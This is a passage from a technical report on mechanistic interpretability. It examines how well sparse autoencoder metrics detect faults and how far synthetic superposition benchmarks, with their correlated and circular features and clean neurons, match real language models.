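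Chanin instead damaged a released SAE for Gemma-2-2B in two ways. One version kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder, so each latent fired at the usual times but added some other latent's direction. The other had random weights, with a threshold that kept about the same number of latents active.

| SAE | Sparse probing | Automatic interpretation | RAVEL | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 |
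| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder didn't change the sparse probing or automatic interpretation scores, because both depend only on when latents fire. A latent could therefore have an accurate label but an unrelated steering direction, and neither score would reveal the mismatch.

This also changes what the frozen-decoder results mean. With the decoder fixed, the encoder can still learn when concepts occur, which is all these two scores measure. The frozen encoder is a better test of the scores, and it did worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 on automatic interpretation, where guessing gives 0.5.

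RAVEL did detect the shuffled decoder. But the frozen decoder of Korznikov and colleagues also had random directions, and it scored about 0.55 on the same model, far above the shuffled decoder's 0.29. It probably scored higher because its encoder had learned to work with those directions, whereas shuffling breaks the match between encoder and decoder. So RAVEL can detect a mismatch between an SAE's encoder and decoder, but nobody has shown that it ranks SAEs by how closely their directions match the model's features.

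Automatic interpretation can miss faults in the encoder too. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, the second language model is given 50 texts that activate a latent, at various strengths, and 50 random texts that don't. Suppose a latent for words starting with S fails to fire on "short", as in the earlier example of absorption. This failure lowers the score only if one of the random texts contains "short" and no other S word, which will seldom happen.

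The test is better at detecting a second meaning. If half of the activating texts show a meaning that the description omits, the score can't be much above 0.75. Smaller amounts of mixing are harder to notice, because a latent can score 0.90 even if the description misses a fifth of the texts that activate it.

SAEs can also score highly on a model that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that, in many settings, SAEs for randomly initialised Pythia models got interpretation and reconstruction scores similar to those for trained models. One plausible reason is that random layers still preserve which word went in, so a latent can respond consistently to one word. The latent's description would be correct, but it would describe the input rather than anything the model had learned to compute.

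### Differences too small to measure

Researchers often use these scores to choose between similar SAEs, so random variation also matters. Chanin ran each score five times on one released SAE, changing only the random seed. For probing with one latent, two single runs had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between the trained SAE and the best baseline on that test is 0.03, which is below this threshold. The gap is somewhat more reliable because it compares averages over three runs, but the data could fit either no difference or a real one.

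The gap on automatic interpretation was also 0.03, from single runs with 200 latents each. In Chanin's tests, scores for the same SAE varied with a standard deviation of about 0.01 at that sample size. The gap is therefore about twice the typical chance difference between two runs, which suggests that training gives a real but small advantage.

A variant of sparse probing based on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues was the most reliable score, with a threshold of 0.004 for one latent. TPP at its standard setting was the least reliable, with a standard deviation of 39% of its average.

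Even stable scores may disagree on which SAE is best. When Chanin compared two very different types of SAE, the scores broadly agreed, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. Among four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs, the average correlation was only 0.08. Each of the four was trained from three random starts, and for many scores, the best SAE was different for each start.

Comparisons between studies are even less reliable, because researchers set up automatic interpretation in different ways. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied the set-up for four versions of the score on two models and found that these differences in set-up explain most of the variation in the results. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes that the score rarely distinguishes between SAE types and proposes additional criteria, such as whether latents duplicate one another.

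Reconstruction is the most stable score, and it separated trained SAEs from frozen ones better than the other scores did. But a reliable improvement in reconstruction may move an SAE away from the true features, as happened with the Matching Pursuit SAEs.

### Tests with a known target

Labelled concepts can replace some of the missing ground truth. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used images with labelled concepts to compare trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. One existing score hardly distinguished them, and another rated the untrained SAE above the trained ones. Scores that matched latents to the labelled concepts were much lower for the untrained SAE and the random activations. However, people chose these concepts, and the model may divide the images differently.

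A second check, which needs no labels, is whether SAEs trained from different random starts agree. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) proposes it after finding that SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2 had high interpretation scores, even though their latents didn't recur from one start to another. This check can also miss errors, because the training loss rewards absorption whatever the start, so several SAEs can make the same mistake.

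A causal test needs a specific behaviour to control. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested whether directions from 15 sparse dictionaries could control a known gate inside an astronomy model. All 15 did better than a random direction of the same size, so the dictionaries had captured something real. But 13 of them did worse than a simple difference in means, and reconstruction quality did not predict which two would do better. Changing only the random seed shifted the success rate by up to 18 percentage points, so the result for one dictionary is weak evidence about others trained in the same way.

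## How far synthetic features resemble those of real networks

Synthetic data let researchers check the tools against known answers, but most of the synthetic tests assumed that features fire nearly independently, that their directions are unrelated to their meanings, that each feature has exactly one direction, and that features far outnumber dimensions. If a real network breaks one of these assumptions, a tool may do better or worse on it than it did on the synthetic tests.

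### Overlap that helps

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) replaced independent features with words from Wikipedia articles. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding ones like "the", and recorded which of them occurred in each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs as a list of ones and zeros. They then trained the autoencoder from the 2022 toy model to compress about 1.6 million of these lists into fewer dimensions, a set-up they call Bag-of-Words Superposition. They still know every true feature value, but the correlations between features now come from real text.

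The earlier example of "December" and "Christmas" shows why correlations matter. Suppose each word occurs in 5% of texts and a network has one dimension for both. It could store them in opposite directions, as in the first section, or in the same direction. If both directions are 1/√2, the activation is (f₁ + f₂)/√2, and the reading for either word is ½f₁ + ½f₂. When both words occur, each reading is 1, half from the word itself and half from interference. When only one occurs, both readings are ½.

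The best arrangement depends on how often the words occur together. These are the average squared errors, summed over both words, with no bias:

| Storage | Independent (together in 0.25% of texts) | Together in 4% of texts | Together in 1% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 0.0475 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Opposite directions | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| One word only | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Opposite directions are almost ten times better than a shared direction for independent words, but eight times worse for words that usually occur together.

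A tool that treats all overlap as noise would give misleading results for this network. The average squared interference that Borobia and colleagues measured is 1 for both arrangements, because squaring removes the sign. Subtracting the interference that "December" causes from the reading for "Christmas" would lower that reading from 1 to ½ on texts with both words.

The last column shows the error when correlations change. If a network learned the shared direction from texts where the words occurred together 4% of the time, its error quadruples when that rate falls to 1%. Prieto and colleagues also note that interference fits the signal less well when the correlations in new data differ from those in training. This is one way a compositional shift could cause errors even if the network handled the original data well.

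With more features, the same idea leads to principal component analysis, because the best autoencoder without a ReLU projects the features onto the m dimensions in which they vary most. If the features vary in only m dimensions, the reconstruction is perfect, and the interference on feature i equals (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, where wᵢ is its direction. The interference is then proportional to the feature, and adding it to the feature's own signal, ‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ, gives exactly fᵢ.

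This solution also needs much smaller weights. Storing 10,000 features at full length and filtering the interference with a ReLU takes a total squared weight of about 10,000, while projecting them onto 1,000 dimensions takes 1,000. Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, therefore favours helpful overlap.

Real text only approximately fits into so few dimensions, so the trained autoencoders used both methods. For example, they reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames fairly well in context (explaining more than half the variance) but barely when each word was active alone. In 81% of the validation samples containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction.

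Some made-up numbers show how this can work. Let the direction for "Beatles" have a squared length of 0.6 and an inner product of 0.2 with the direction for each of three surnames, and let the bias be −0.6. "Beatles" alone gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. With the three surnames, it gives 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.6. The surnames without "Beatles" give 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so there is no false positive.

Testing this network one feature at a time would suggest that it doesn't store "Beatles". Unlike this network, the triangle read single features perfectly but failed on combinations. Steering could also be misleading, because adding the "Beatles" direction to an empty activation wouldn't change the reading, while adding it to the activation from a text about the band would.

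### Directions that follow meaning

In the bag-of-words autoencoders, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters were distinct with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800. They returned at 800 when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, because January occurs more often with December and February than with August. Words such as "Christmas" and "summer" lay near the months they tend to occur with. December therefore raised the reading for "Christmas", while the contributions from all twelve months nearly cancelled out.

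Researchers had already seen such clusters and circles in language models. This match is better evidence of realism than SynthSAEBench's, because nobody built the circle into the autoencoder. But an autoencoder that records which words occur is much simpler than a language model, which also has to use its features to predict the next word.

The same correlations can also produce different arrangements, depending on how many dimensions the model has. In a smaller experiment with twelve features correlated in a circle, the ReLU autoencoder arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it stored them as opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each its own dimension. In the bag-of-words model, the months lost their circular arrangement at a smaller number of dimensions than the Roman numerals did. A single network can therefore contain several of the arrangements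 that researchers usually study separately in synthetic tests.

These results weaken the case for Vompa's guarantee on linear probes, which assumes that feature directions are unrelated to which features occur together. Suppose that in the earlier example with 16,384 features, ten of the 34 active features are related to an absent one, each with a cosine similarity of 0.2 to it. Together they would add 2 to its reading, twice the strength of a real firing. A trained probe could learn to compensate, but plain projection would show the absent feature as strongly present. False positives would then mostly be related concepts, such as "Christmas" in texts about December, which a person checking the results might find plausible.

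*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why features might share dimensions. Incidental interference occurs when a network packs unrelated features, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, into the same dimensions because they rarely occur together. Structural interference comes from a relationship the network needs to represent, such as the order of the weekdays. Undoing incidental interference makes a network easier to read, but undoing structural interference discards information.

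Their example has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in one plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. An ordinary feature-extraction method would return five separate vectors and lose the fact that they belong to two groups. To recover the groups, Ivanov and colleagues use the frame operator,

F = W₁W₁ᵀ + W₂W₂ᵀ + … + WₙWₙᵀ

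This matrix, F, appeared as Σ in the formula for the best linear probe. It doesn't depend on the order of the features. Its eigenvectors are the directions that it only stretches, and its eigenvalues are the stretch factors. Here F stretches every vector in the triangle's plane by 3/2 and every vector along the coin's line by 2. The reciprocals, 2/3 and 1/2, are the fractions of a dimension that each feature gets in a triangle and in an opposite pair.

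One can then calculate what share of each feature's squared length lies in each of these subspaces. "Rock" lies entirely in the subspace with eigenvalue 3/2 and "heads" entirely in the one with eigenvalue 2, so they can't interfere. Ivanov and colleagues prove that in toy models that use all their capacity, every feature lies entirely in one such subspace.

The eigenvalues don't always separate unrelated groups. If a second triangle in a perpendicular plane replaced the coin, F would stretch all four dimensions by 3/2, and the two triangles would fall into one subspace even though they don't interfere.

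The geometry alone also cannot show whether interference is structural. The 2022 toy model arranges three unrelated, equally rare features in the same triangle as rock, paper and scissors, so F is the same for both. Telling them apart would require examining which features occur together or how later layers use the arrangement. For a language model, one would also need the feature directions. If these came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), splitting, absorption and mixing would all affect F.

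### Features that take up more than one direction

Some circles appear to play a part in a model's computation, as well as reflecting which words occur together. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), Engels, Michaud and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar directions and found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. Their experiments indicated that language models use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

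Prieto and colleagues distinguish features that record whether something is present from features that record a value, such as an angle or a coordinate. They trained a small network to predict the direction from one US city to another, using the 1,000 largest cities. No pair of cities occurred more than once, so correlations in the data couldn't create a map. Yet a linear probe trained on some of the cities explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of the others.

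They then checked whether the network used these coordinates. When they kept only the directions for the coordinates and set the rest (over 90% of the dimensions) to a constant, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 93.2%. When they removed only the coordinates, it fell to 22.4%, about the same as guessing among four quadrants. A network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, gave similar results for the sines and cosines that make up its circle.

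The amount of superposition in this network depends on what counts as a feature. If each city is a feature, the network represents 1,000 features in two dimensions. If the features are longitude and latitude, there are two, and they need not overlap.

An SAE will tend to divide a circle into arcs. Suppose an activation can lie anywhere on a circle of radius 1 and the SAE has n latents spaced evenly around it, with one active at a time. The average error, as a share of the activation's squared length, is

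½(1 − sin(2π/n)/(2π/n))

| Latents on the circle | Average error |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18% |
| 12 | 2.3% |
| 24 | 0.57% |
| 48 | 0.14% |

Four latents could reconstruct the circle perfectly if two were active at a time, one for the horizontal coordinate and one for the vertical. But the sparsity penalty favours having only one active, so the autoencoder tends to learn many latents that each cover a narrow arc. Each latent could have a clear label, such as "early spring", even though none represents the angle. Inspecting the labels one by one would miss the circle, but Engels and colleagues showed that grouping similar latents can recover it.

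Dividing a circle more finely can also leave too few latents for other features. Suppose the circle is active on 10% of inputs. Going from 12 latents to 24 reduces the SAE's average error by about 0.0017, or 0.00014 per added latent. A latent for an ordinary feature of strength 1 reduces the error by an amount equal to that feature's frequency. Each latent added to the circle would therefore reduce the error more, on average, than a latent for any such feature that occurs on fewer than about one in 7,000 inputs.

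Adding latents reduces the error more slowly for shapes with more dimensions, so the problem can be worse. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), Michaud, Gorton and McGrath modelled how SAEs divide their latents between such shapes and ordinary features. They found conditions under which an SAE learns far fewer features than it has latents, but left open whether SAEs trained on real models meet those conditions. The synthetic benchmarks in earlier sections can't show this fault, because each of their features has a single direction.

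Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, raises a different objection to single directions. Hewitt trained one steering vector to make a language model do four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was added. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated third. Both results conflict with the idea that a direction stands for one concept and its length for intensity. If that were so, a stronger edit should give more of the same concept, and a sum of two directions should give both concepts.

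These vectors show that such behaviour can be found by searching for it, but they don't show how often it happens with ordinary feature directions. The result also concerns how the model processes an edit, which can be very nonlinear even if the model stores features linearly. In the earlier example with random directions, a strong edit disturbed many unrelated features, although all were stored linearly. Hewitt acknowledges that linear probes and additive steering often work well, and recommends testing each intervention instead of assuming that the model will respond to it in a simple way.

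### What counts as one job

In late 2026, several groups reported that neurons are much cleaner than researchers had thought, which was the strongest challenge to the assumption of heavy overlap. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, but called the audits behind this estimate preliminary. When Cammarata looked more closely at small samples of strong activations, about 97% did not seem to be arbitrary mixtures. In 2023, Bills and colleagues had counted only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 as interpretable, even by their most generous measure. The two studies used different models, tools and definitions of a clean neuron.

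One neuron in Cammarata's essay responds to the Titanic. Its weaker activations include stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. These could count as several functions or as one function with related offshoots. An automated tool also listed some apparently unrelated functions for this neuron. Many of these turned out to be cases where the next word was "boat", which the tool had missed because it used only the preceding text.

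A neuron's job can be defined in at least three ways, and they can give different answers:

- **By its inputs.** A neuron has one job if the texts that activate it share a topic. This is how most early studies judged neurons.
- **By its part in a computation.** Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped its firings accordingly. Different topics can count as one job if the same computation handles them.
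- **By its output.** Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens to read what each neuron adds to the model's output. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

The neuron that adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel author has two functions if judged by its inputs, but only one if judged by its output. Judging by output makes a neuron more likely to count as having one function, because it always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation. The rate of about 1% for neurons with two unrelated concepts at once therefore doesn't mean that the other 99% respond to only one topic.

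The right definition depends on the tool. Someone who wants to steer a model with a neuron mainly needs its output to be consistent. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. They also found that neurons were better than keyword search at detecting harmful text, a task where the inputs matter, but usually worse than trained classifiers.

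How a feature is displayed also affects how interpretable people judge it to be. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied features from an SAE variant trained on the image model DINOv3, because they expected single neurons to mix concepts. In a small blinded study, four people and two AI models viewed images generated for 100 features and rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly the images shared a meaning. The people's ratings averaged 1.92 and 1.95 for images from two older methods and 2.92 for images from a new one. All three methods were applied to the same features, so the percentage of neurons or latents judged "interpretable" depends partly on the method used to display them.

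Cammarata also questions toy models' built-in assumption that the list of features is fixed. When a toy model has less room, it must drop features or make them overlap. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones instead had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. If networks generally respond to limited space this way, synthetic tests with a fixed list of features will exaggerate how much neurons in real networks mix features.

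### Clean neurons and a crowded residual stream

Most of the probes, SAEs and steering directions in this report work on the residual stream, where features can be superposed even when every neuron is clean. For example, three neurons could each respond to exactly one concept and write their outputs into a two-dimensional residual stream along the directions of the triangle. Each neuron would be perfectly clean, but the residual stream would have all the problems of the triangle.

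The number of neurons a model uses suggests how crowded its residual stream could be. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in a Qwen model's selected experts (groups of neurons that the model uses only for some tokens), and the loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if the loss may rise by the same amount. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

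The residual stream of the largest Gemma 3 model has 5,376 dimensions, so more than 50 necessary neurons write into it for every dimension. If their output vectors were random and equally strong, then by the last layer the interference from other neurons would be about seven times as large as any one neuron's signal. So the model can't be storing all these outputs as separate, linearly readable features with random directions. Many neurons probably contribute to the same features, and later layers may ignore or overwrite some of their outputs.

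These counts don't show that the neurons are polysemantic, since a large model could use many neurons that each do one thing. inneratom-ai found that neurons inside experts look unusually selective partly because the model has already sorted the tokens before they reach those neurons. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. No one has run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, and its sorting depends less on which token it receives.

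Two theoretical arguments also suggest more overlap in the residual stream than among neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that overlap everywhere would create too much noise and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Linsefors adds that a method for decomposing a model's weights found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons. Shi and colleagues describe a related proof by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of logical tasks, a network needs more width to compute every answer than a layer needs to store the answers. Neither argument measures the overlap in a real residual stream.

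Overlap in the residual stream also makes a network's weights harder to interpret. Suppose one clean neuron writes along a vector u and a later one reads along v. The strength of the connection between the neurons is the inner product of u and v, which will rarely be exactly zero even if the neurons are unrelated. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They point out that these weights would remain even with a perfect set of features, because the features still have to pass through the narrow residual stream.

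Some interference weights may never matter. In the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found many connections whose two features were never active together in millions of tokens. To separate useful connections from harmful ones, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and scored each connection by how much it changes the output and whether the change helps. Reading neurons directly avoids the need to decode the residual stream for whatever those neurons compute, but tracing how they affect one another still requires separating real connections from interference.
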